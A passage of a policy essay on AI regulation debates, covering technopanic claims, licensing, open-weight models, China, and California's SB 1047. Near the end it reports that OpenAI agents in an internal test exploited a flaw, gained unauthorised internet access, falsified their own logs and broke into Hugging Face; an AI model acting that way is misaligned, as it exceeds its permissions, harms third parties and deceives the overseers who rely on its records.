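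Loss of control is harder to test, although some testing is possible. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Such a test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not what a much more capable model would do with an opportunity that no tester could safely provide. Andreessen's prediction that AI might produce "a material utopia" has the same defect, since no experiment could refute it in advance.

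Critics who thought the evidence for catastrophe was thin tried to explain why so many informed people believed in it. Andreessen said the movement had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues pointed instead to incentives. They argued that some organisations practised "Panic-as-a-Business" because donors fund work on extinction, and noted that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars in the field. They accused AI companies of "AI Panic Marketing", on the grounds that a product seems more valuable to buyers if it might destroy the world. Newspapers also spread the alarm, and an editor at *The Guardian* reported that an article about the worst outcomes of AI had drawn five times as many readers as one about the best.

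The primer's most useful evidence concerns the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers who interviewed early signatories found that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One said he disagreed "with almost every line". The letter's long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that experts expected extinction. But the incentive theory doesn't fit everyone who did expect it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI methods, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and he was neither selling a chatbot nor raising money for an institute.

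The primer says at the outset that AI can pose real threats and that calling something a technopanic does not make the technology harmless, but it gives little space to whether any of the alarming claims are true. It warns that fear has produced some of the worst policies in American history, such as the internment of Japanese Americans, and it is right that frightened politicians make bad laws. It also reports that the number of AI bills in state legislatures rose from over 90 by mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024. Some of that growth surely came from alarm, but a technology used by hundreds of millions of people would attract many bills anyway, on subjects from faked images to school essays.

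### The cost of waiting

Every delay also postpones any good the technology would have done. Thierer's report calls these losses the hidden costs "of saying no". On an online forum, Thierer quoted a warning from Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas that suppressing a risk in one place often just moves it elsewhere. For example, a country that slows its own laboratories might end up importing models from a less careful country.

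Andreessen put this in moral terms in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He argued that slowing AI would cost lives and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a campaign against progress, and named Postrel and Beff Jezos among the patron saints of techno-optimism. Beff Jezos is the pen name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who had helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. Its followers hold that the growth of intelligence follows from the laws of thermodynamics and that people should speed it up. Some of them don't much mind whether humans or machines inherit the future. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a study of 14 texts by leading figures in AI, found that their views varied and became more polarised after ChatGPT appeared. Several acknowledged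 risks mainly to introduce technological solutions to them.

The murder argument doesn't remove the need to compare probabilities. If everyone who delays a cure is a murderer, then so is everyone who releases a model that helps somebody start an epidemic. A licence would also have delayed less than the argument implies. Doctors could have kept using every existing model, and every new one below the threshold, while the agency examined the next frontier model. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, though no law required this. If a licence had required only tests that careful companies already ran, the extra delay would have been short. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in drug regulation, too, most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. The danger for companies is that an agency will usually want more experiments than they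 would have chosen to run.

Haydn Belfield, who researched global catastrophes at the University of Cambridge, has argued that markets alone cannot prevent extinction. Ordinary economics supports this. A company that takes extra care bears the full cost of any delay, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit, and people who are not yet born cannot pay for their own survival. Competition makes things worse, because a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. Libertarians can reply, correctly, that governments are also short-sighted and can be as reckless as companies, particularly with weapons. A market failure is therefore not enough to justify a licence, but it does undermine the hope that companies' own interests will take care of the problem.

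Andreessen's alternative for dealing with misuse was to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He pointed out that making a biological weapon was already a crime. But criminal penalties would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die, so his plan has to rely mostly on defence. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed the idea of defence much further in *My techno-optimism*, an essay of November 2023. He agreed that technology had made life enormously better and that delaying it was harmful, but he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might replace humans as the most capable minds on the planet. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is much harder to break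 into.

Buterin did not expect the pursuit of profit to produce these in time, so somebody would have to choose to develop them first. Andreessen, by contrast, wanted all of AI to go as fast as possible. Buterin was just as wary of handing control to a single authority. He had run a series of online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group, and most respondents to each poll chose the delay. The primer lists him among the leading donors to effective altruism, the movement it blames for much of the panic, and records that he gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. His example shows how little the primer's categories reveal about what a person believes.

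His programme does not require licensing AI developers, and it would be useful even if the catastrophe argument is wrong. It is much more convincing as a defence against disease and hacking than against a machine that acts against its makers. Clean air protects people from a germ regardless of who made it, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a system smarter than its opponents.

### Licensing and speech

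Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* treats AI rules partly as a question of free expression. It draws on the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who argued in 1983 that the law should punish unlawful electronic speech "after the fact, not by prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring permission before someone may speak, and American courts are more hostile to it than to almost any other restriction on speech. The EFF's victory in the 1990s concerned such a requirement, after the government told a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program.

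Andreessen's fear was broader. He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove more and more material, and he expected them to do the same to AI, which he thought would become "the control layer for everything in the world". He wrongly believed that people worried about hate speech and misinformation had introduced the term "alignment", which came from Yudkowsky and others worried about extinction.

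His prediction about officials was better. *Frontier AI Regulation* included producing highly persuasive disinformation among its four examples of dangerous abilities, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. In June 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about the release of its LLaMA model, and mentioned spam and harassment among the harms. Three months later the two senators proposed a body that could refuse licences. An official who can block a model because it might help to kill millions of people could easily be tempted to block another because it is rude or argues persuasively for a party the official opposes.

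That argument supports a narrow licence at least as much as it supports having none. A law could restrict the agency to a short list of physical dangers and forbid it to consider opinions. The speech objection is also much stronger against a rule that stops people from publishing a model, which affects open-weight developers most, than against a rule for companies that sell access to a model on their own computers. Selling a service is closer to conduct than publishing is, and governments license many services that consist largely of talking, such as legal advice.

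### Would drug-style approval work?

Most of these arguments can be made without relying on distrust of government. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell, a student there, asked what makes approval regulation possible. They took no position on whether it is a good idea, even for medicines. The table compares several of their conditions with the situation of frontier models.

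| What drug approval relies on | Frontier models |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined product, usually one molecule | Poor fit: developers update a model after release, and customers retrain it or connect it to other software |
| A manageable number of known companies | Good fit for training, which few can afford, but worse once others adapt the model |
| Tests for known harms, such as liver damage | Poor fit: nobody has a complete list of the possible harms or reliable odds for them |
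| A regulator that can see development and testing | Mixed: large data centres are conspicuous, but outsiders cannot easily tell what is running in them |

The most serious problem is the lack of tests. A drug regulator can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who did not, but no such sample exists for catastrophes. A drug also mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model can harm people who have never heard of it. Without good tests, an agency would either approve everything or make arbitrary decisions, and Andreessen's complaint about untestable forecasts is most persuasive here. It is weaker as a reason for doing nothing, because ignorance about harms is also why people wanted oversight. Carpenter and Ezell think experience with milder rules and better evaluation methods could fill some of the gaps. The FDA's standards developed alongside the science of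 drug testing.

Their analysis also complicates the argument about capture. They suspect that approval works best in an industry with only a few large companies, because the regulator can monitor them all. If so, the concentration that Andreessen feared would make the system easier to run, and an agency might come to prefer a concentrated industry. They add that drug companies have good reason to please the regulator, because a good reputation can make the next approval faster and more likely. This incentive encourages honest testing of medicines, but it would encourage obedience if officials could reward or punish companies for other reasons.

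Guha and colleagues asked of every proposal whether companies could comply with it and whether compliance would reduce the harm. They had doubts about licensing on both counts. A single standard is hard to write for a model that people use for thousands of purposes, and no existing agency had the staff to apply one. They recalled that in 2010 commentators feared amateurs would soon use synthetic biology to make deadly viruses at home. This did not happen, and most of the amateurs were still learning the basics. On biological weapons, they suggested that governments might do better to watch the laboratories and suppliers an attacker would need, because there are far fewer of them than copies of AI models.

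This is good advice for that danger. It helps much less with cyberattacks, where the attacker needs no laboratory, and hardly at all with a system that escapes its makers' control. For general AI policy, they recommended reporting of harmful incidents and better supervision of private auditors, and advised against a new super-agency. Thierer could accept much of this without accepting their reasons.

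By 2025 some people who feared AI catastrophe agreed with part of the libertarian critique. Helen Toner's essay *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*, published that June, used Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis to criticise her own side. She thought several popular safety proposals relied on concentrating control over AI in a few trusted hands, which would damage the open-ended trial and error on which progress depends. But she did not dismiss the fears, because she thought very capable AI could itself bring stasis if it let one group or one system take charge of everyone else.

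In her essay, Toner uses Postrel's ideas more fairly than Andreessen does, because a technology that might remove the chance to correct mistakes threatens dynamism as Postrel describes it. Toner was clearer about which remedies she distrusted than about what should replace them, and she presented the essay as a search for an answer.

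## 2023–2026: the defence of open-weight models

A licensing agency could order a company to switch off a model on its own computers, but it could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded. Open-weight models were therefore the hardest case for supporters of licensing. Defending these models also united more of the tech-freedom circles than any other issue in AI policy.

Both sides mostly agree about what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, filter their requests or close their accounts. Anyone can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), which takes far less skill and money than building one and can remove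 the safeguards. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer can then fix the weakness for everyone at once. In December 2023 the French company Mistral, backed by a16z, released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so no court could have recalled it.

Defenders of open-weight models value them because a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and outside researchers can examine it for flaws that its developer missed or hid. A start-up can build on one without fearing that a supplier will raise the price, and no official can take it away from people the government dislikes. Nobody can undo a release, which is an advantage if the main danger is that a few companies or politicians will control AI, but a serious defect if the main danger is a single attacker or a system that its makers may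 need to shut down.

### Does "code is speech" cover model weights?

Defenders of open-weight models thought they had won this fight before, over encryption. The State Department had refused to let Daniel Bernstein publish his encryption program, Snuffle, or the academic paper that described it. The movement took its slogan, "code is speech", from *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the lawsuit EFF brought on his behalf.

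*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that the victory was narrower than the slogan suggests. The trial court held that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, which programmers write and read, and thought that it also protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The appeals court agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, but declined to rule on object code. It then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning. One of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because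 the order targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein thinks weights are much closer to object code than to source code. They are billions of numbers, and even an expert cannot tell what a model does by reading them. People publish them mainly so that computers can run them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is the best way to teach them how it works, but that the padlock is still not speech.

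The best reply is that researchers do learn from weights by analysing them with software, much as astronomers learn from data that nobody could read without it. Rozenshtein considers this comparison but answers that the main use of weights is still to run the model. He is probably right that *Bernstein* does not by itself cover weights. He allows for exceptions, such as a release meant as a political protest or a restriction that stops people from using models at all. The second exception would seldom help open-weight developers, since most people can use a closed model instead.

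In June 2026 EFF applied the principle that code is speech to the export controls on Anthropic's closed models. It acknowledged that AI models "raise new questions" and that real cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited regulation. Its stronger point was that the government had imposed the controls without clear or fair standards, which would be objectionable even if weights were not speech. Others also doubted that the speech argument would be enough. Dean Ball, who had helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote that supporters needed to get beyond "'code is speech' copium" and find good test cases, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Mowshowitz replied to the lawyer Preston Byrne and others that code is technically speech, but that governments already regulate a lot of speech.

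TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) starts from the text models write rather than from their weights. This looks more promising, because text is more familiar as speech than a list of numbers, and readers have rights of their own. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the status of weights is unclear and wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set a precedent for this in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it ruled that a film censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go promptly to a judge. Similar rules for models would answer much of EFF's complaint without settling the legal status of weights.

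Encryption is an imperfect precedent for policy as well as for law. It mostly protects its users, and officials feared losing the ability to read messages. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, including someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers.

### The campaign of 2023 and 2024

On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that openness makes AI safer. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as well as academics and digital-rights campaigners. The order required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and the department's NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

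EFF, Andreessen Horowitz and several think tanks filed comments in favour of openness, though not all for the same reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a joint comment warning that courts might find export controls on weights unconstitutional. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also relied on the First Amendment, and added that open models would increase competition and were useful to small nonprofits like the institute. It called the distinction between open and closed models "somewhat arbitrary". This is partly right, since a developer can publish weights but not training data, or give weights only to approved researchers. But the other side worries that once anyone can download the weights, the developer has lost control of them.

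The most influential argument came from an academic paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. It proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should estimate its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. The estimate should cover who might misuse the model and how, how great the risk is without it, and what defences already exist. It should also include evidence that the model adds to the risk, an assessment of how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the estimate. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these elements.

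The framework did not always favour openness. NTIA reported that people were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, and that closed providers could prevent this more easily. Many of these models were too small to count as "dual-use foundation models" under Biden's order, which set the threshold at tens of billions of parameters.

NTIA adopted the framework in a stricter form. To count as marginal, a risk had to exceed each of the risks from closed models, other technologies, and open models already in circulation. The last comparison makes sense when deciding whether to restrict one particular model, because blocking it achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But small increases can add up. If each of ten successive releases raised the chance of a serious attack by a tenth, each would look minor compared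 with the one before, yet together they would multiply the original risk by about 2.6. NTIA partly recognised this, and warned that the existence of unsafe open models did not make it wise to release another.

In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It had found no evidence that existing models, open or closed, helped people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It dealt with loss of human control in a footnote, where it said AI agents were still too limited for a meaningful discussion.

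NTIA also rejected the hands-off policy that many libertarians wanted. It proposed that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for particular dangers, and keep the option of restricting future models. Officials would track the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". In one of the report's examples, someone with a master's degree could build a weapon with a model's help, using materials that a specialist supplier can sell without legal restriction. The government might then restrict either the models or the materials. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

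For its central idea, NTIA cited filings from Bommasani and colleagues, a working group on AI policy, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body. For the point that nobody can withdraw a model once it is released, it cited the Partnership on AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It mentioned the constitutional argument in one sentence, among the drawbacks of restriction. NTIA used the academics' definition of marginal risk almost word for word, which is good evidence that they influenced the report. The libertarian groups and a16z wanted a similar result, but that does not show they helped bring it about.

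### DeepSeek and the argument about China

One of NTIA's worries was that China could use American open models to build military systems and avoid some of the effects of American chip export controls, because those models were better than most closed models made elsewhere. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, R1, that came close to the best American reasoning models. Andreessen called it both "AI's Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world".

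DeepSeek strengthened the old argument about rogue states, because an American ban on open weights would now leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones. It also brought openness new supporters, who cared less about free speech than about whose technology other countries would adopt. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights, but called for the government to create a supportive environment for those who did, partly by helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

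Chinese models spread quickly anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models there in 2026. They add that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen. The OpenRouter figures exaggerate China's share of all AI use because the service's customers are developers who like to switch models, but the upward trend is clear.

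Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after Washington restricted Anthropic's, and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the restrictions explain at most the timing of the release and the marketing, though they did help make the advertising believable.

For libertarians, the drawback of supporting open models for national advantage is that it gives the government no reason to protect people who prefer a foreign model. Beijing may not reliably support openness either. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

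### The fight over Chinese models in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. The White House and members of Congress discussed proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. The administration had earlier considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It had also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have required American users to get a licence. SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also raised the possibility of sanctions.

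The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia organised and Microsoft hosts. Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, Meta and Palantir signed it. Google and OpenAI joined days later, after people had noticed their absence. The letter acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and are hard to trace or reverse, but it argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and many of the others build products on those models.

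Anthropic did not sign. In the company's *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He argued that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, which is essentially the libertarian argument. He wanted instead to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale copying of American models, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

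The critic Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". His suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and sells access to closed ones. His charge is unfair to the proposal on chips, which concerns hardware. It is stronger against mandatory testing, because a test that can block a release is effectively a licence requirement, and open models will often fail if testers assume that users will remove the safeguards. Amodei answered that weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, and that tests should establish how dangerous an open model is. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which means that China would have to agree.

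The dispute about copying concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but American companies complain that Chinese rivals use fake accounts to query theirs on a huge scale. In April the White House promised to help companies detect this, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that could lead to sanctions on offenders. By early August, senior Trump officials had become more vocal about distillation as a form of Chinese intellectual property theft, Axios reported.

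It is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Amodei wrote that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If he is right, Chinese open models partly depend on American closed ones, and better enforcement would make them fall further behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser, by contrast, argue that chip controls pushed China to develop a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry.

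The open letter defended distillation as a normal technique and called for targeted action against unlawful copying. The Atlantic Council similarly suggested that the government prosecute fraud and theft of trade secrets rather than prohibit a whole class of models. Amodei agreed that the remedy should be targeted. Libertarians who care about both contracts and open competition can accept that position because it punishes fraudulent access without banning the resulting models, but it would also leave models built on stolen outputs in circulation.

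In August the White House finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. Axios reported that the scheme explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. It therefore puts the most pressure on models that a company could still withdraw. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Republicans disagree about what to do next. giga.law's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* reports that Senator Jim Banks wants incentives for American companies to publish open models and tighter limits on Chinese developers' use of American chips. Andreessen Horowitz and EFF would probably welcome more open models, but EFF defends them as a matter of expression, while Banks wants them to reduce dependence on China.

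### Models that can hack

By October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, but the best open ones were only a few months behind. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that in late September Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest open model, a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment needs independent checking. The table compares the answers to the main questions in Kapoor and colleagues' framework, as applied to hacking, in 2024 and now.

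| Question | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What might attackers do with an open model? | Mostly write convincing phishing messages | Find and exploit unknown flaws in software |
| What could they use instead? | Free hacking tools and closed models | Closed models of similar or greater ability, whose makers screen requests and close accounts |
| What defences exist? | Message filters and software updates | The same, plus AI that finds flaws before attackers do |
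| Is there evidence of added risk? | NTIA called it unclear | Anthropic says yes about GLM-5.3 |

The second row has changed the most. When no model was much good at hacking, open models' lack of filters hardly mattered. Some closed models are now very good at it, and their filters and account bans protect people, but a comparable open model has neither. "Little marginal risk" was a reasonable summary of the evidence on cyberattacks in 2024, but it is no longer a safe assumption about the strongest open models.

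Supporters can reply that defenders get the model too, and for software this is a serious argument. A company can use an open model to search its own code without showing that code to anyone else. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly people install the repairs. Suppose that an open model matches the best closed one after four months, and that defenders use those months to write fixes for every flaw the closed model finds. If people install the fixes on half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 6 percent will still be exposed when the open model arrives. If they fix only a tenth each month, about 66 percent will be. These numbers are invented, but large cloud companies probably resemble the first case, and hospitals with old equipment the second.

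The reply is much weaker for biology. Amodei pointed out that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. He presented this as a worry for testers to investigate rather than an established fact about current models.

A particular restriction may not help even if the marginal risk is large. An American rule against publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A rule would do more good if American developers were about to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any open model from China, because attackers would not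 already have an equivalent.

The July letter does not say what its signatories would do in that case. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw, but NTIA had warned two years earlier that evidence of an open model's harms might arrive only after its release. NTIA suggested testing closed models first and using the months before open ones caught up, but that time helps only if officials have already decided which results would justify keeping a model closed.

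## 2024–2026: California's SB 1047 and the disclosure laws that followed

NTIA had advised the federal government to collect evidence before restricting any model. That year, California's legislature tried to make developers produce that evidence, starting before they trained a model. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, but three states have since passed milder laws that keep parts of it.

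The bill came directly out of the catastrophe argument. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander's account of the campaign, traces part of its origin to an acquaintance who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and heard months later that the senator wanted to help. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the groups that sponsored the bill.

### What the bill first required

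Wiener's first draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, along with any other model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass deaths from a biological weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person.

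A developer that could rule out these dangers certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and follow guidance from the state and recognised experts. They could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. After training, they had to test the model and could then certify it if the results were good enough.

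The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the March draft, the division would review developers' certificates, issue safety standards, accredit outside certifiers and advise the attorney general on possible violations. It could charge developers fees.

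### How the opposition grew

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst, responded within days. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he praised Wiener's record on housing but predicted that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He argued that nobody could know all of a model's capabilities before training it. He also expected the benchmark clause to apply to start-ups, since small teams were building models that matched older frontier models at a fraction of the cost.

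In April, Tyler Cowen published an email from Ball on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball now took a less charitable view of the bill's purpose, writing that it was meant to satisfy "a small group of people" who feared extinction. He called its references to escaping models and autonomous crime "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

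The opposition was still small that month. The Judiciary Committee's analysis lists the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations against the bill, and "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" for it. Over the following months, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator each sent an open letter with hundreds of start-ups, according to Brian Chau's From the New World. Thierer of the R Street Institute objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its harmful uses, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made much the same argument.

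Several prominent academics also opposed SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the bill would stifle open source in the name of safety. His title refers to the electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. He thought lawmakers should regulate such applications rather than the motor itself.

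In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of opposing a state bill (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Zoe Lofgren, the bill's leading critic among them, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected misinformation and deepfakes. She was arguing for different regulation, which Thierer did not want either. OpenAI came out against the bill the same month.

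### The August amendments

Wiener had already answered the start-ups' main complaint in June by limiting the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He announced a larger set of changes on 15 August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the two drafts that followed to 19 and 22 August. These changes mainly responded to Anthropic, which had offered in July to support a narrower bill.

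The changes removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. They also limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard more familiar in American courts. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Ball had objected to the perjury clause and the division in February, but Wiener credited Anthropic, so the changes are good evidence of the company's influence and only weak evidence of Ball's.

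The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training, a developer would have to secure the model, prepare to shut it down and publish a safety plan, with trade secrets removed. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would check its compliance every year.

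The definition of critical harm kept the earlier list of disasters but excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was a version of Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk test. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. Courts could also award damages or order a company to stop. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the division. Its main power was to approve changes to the bill's thresholds and audit rules, and it had no authority over individual models.

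### Did the objections fit the text?

No version of SB 1047 was a licensing regime, because no official had to approve a model before training or release. Ball acknowledged in his first post that developers could "self-certify". The early drafts came closer to licensing than the final text, since a developer that couldn't certify its model had to follow the division's guidance. Under the final text, developers decided whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could challenge them in court. A cautious company might still have checked informally with officials before every release, because nobody knew how a judge would interpret "unreasonable".

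The claim about jail was mostly wrong. Ball wrote that a developer who was mistaken about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The March draft also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model.

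Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* repeated the warning about perjury and added that developers would have to certify safety before they had anything to test. The complaint was reasonable, though a developer could train without a certificate if it accepted the other duties. An executive who signed one at that stage would have been swearing to a prediction, and a hostile prosecutor might have disputed whether the executive believed it. The August amendments removed that risk.

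Some opponents overstated how much certainty the bill demanded. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* refers to an assurance of "zero possibility" that a model would have hazardous capabilities, but the drafts only asked developers to reasonably exclude that possibility. Ball made a similar mistake. To show how easily a hacker could do the same, he posed as the computer manager of a wastewater plant and got GPT-4 to write a phishing email. But the definition he had just quoted required a model to make an attack significantly easier, and criminals could already write such emails without one.

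Ball was right about start-ups, and the benchmark clause would have covered more of them every year. After June his objection mostly no longer applied, because few start-ups spend $100 million on a training run, and a company that adapted someone else's model for less than $10 million had no duties as a developer. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator therefore wrote their letters on behalf of companies that the bill mostly did not regulate, though many of those companies built on open models from Meta, which the bill did regulate.

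The opponents had a much better case on those open models. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled, which answered the complaint that nobody could recall a downloaded model. But the duty of reasonable care also covered modified copies. Meta would have had to consider what people might do after removing a model's safeguards, and to withhold the weights if the resulting risk was unreasonable. This would not have amounted to a ban on open models in 2024, when NTIA had just found little evidence that they helped people build weapons, but by 2026 it might well have become a ban on releasing the most capable ones.

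Ng's comparison with motors has the same weakness as Andreessen's plan to rely on existing laws, because the person who builds the bomb might be dead or abroad, or there might be no human culprit. The developer was also often the only one who could test the model beforehand.

Ball's remark about science fiction is less convincing now. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw during an internal test, gained unauthorised internet access, falsified some of their own activity logs and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not cause mass casualties, but it was a real case of models committing crimes that nobody had told them to commit.

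### Newsom's reasons

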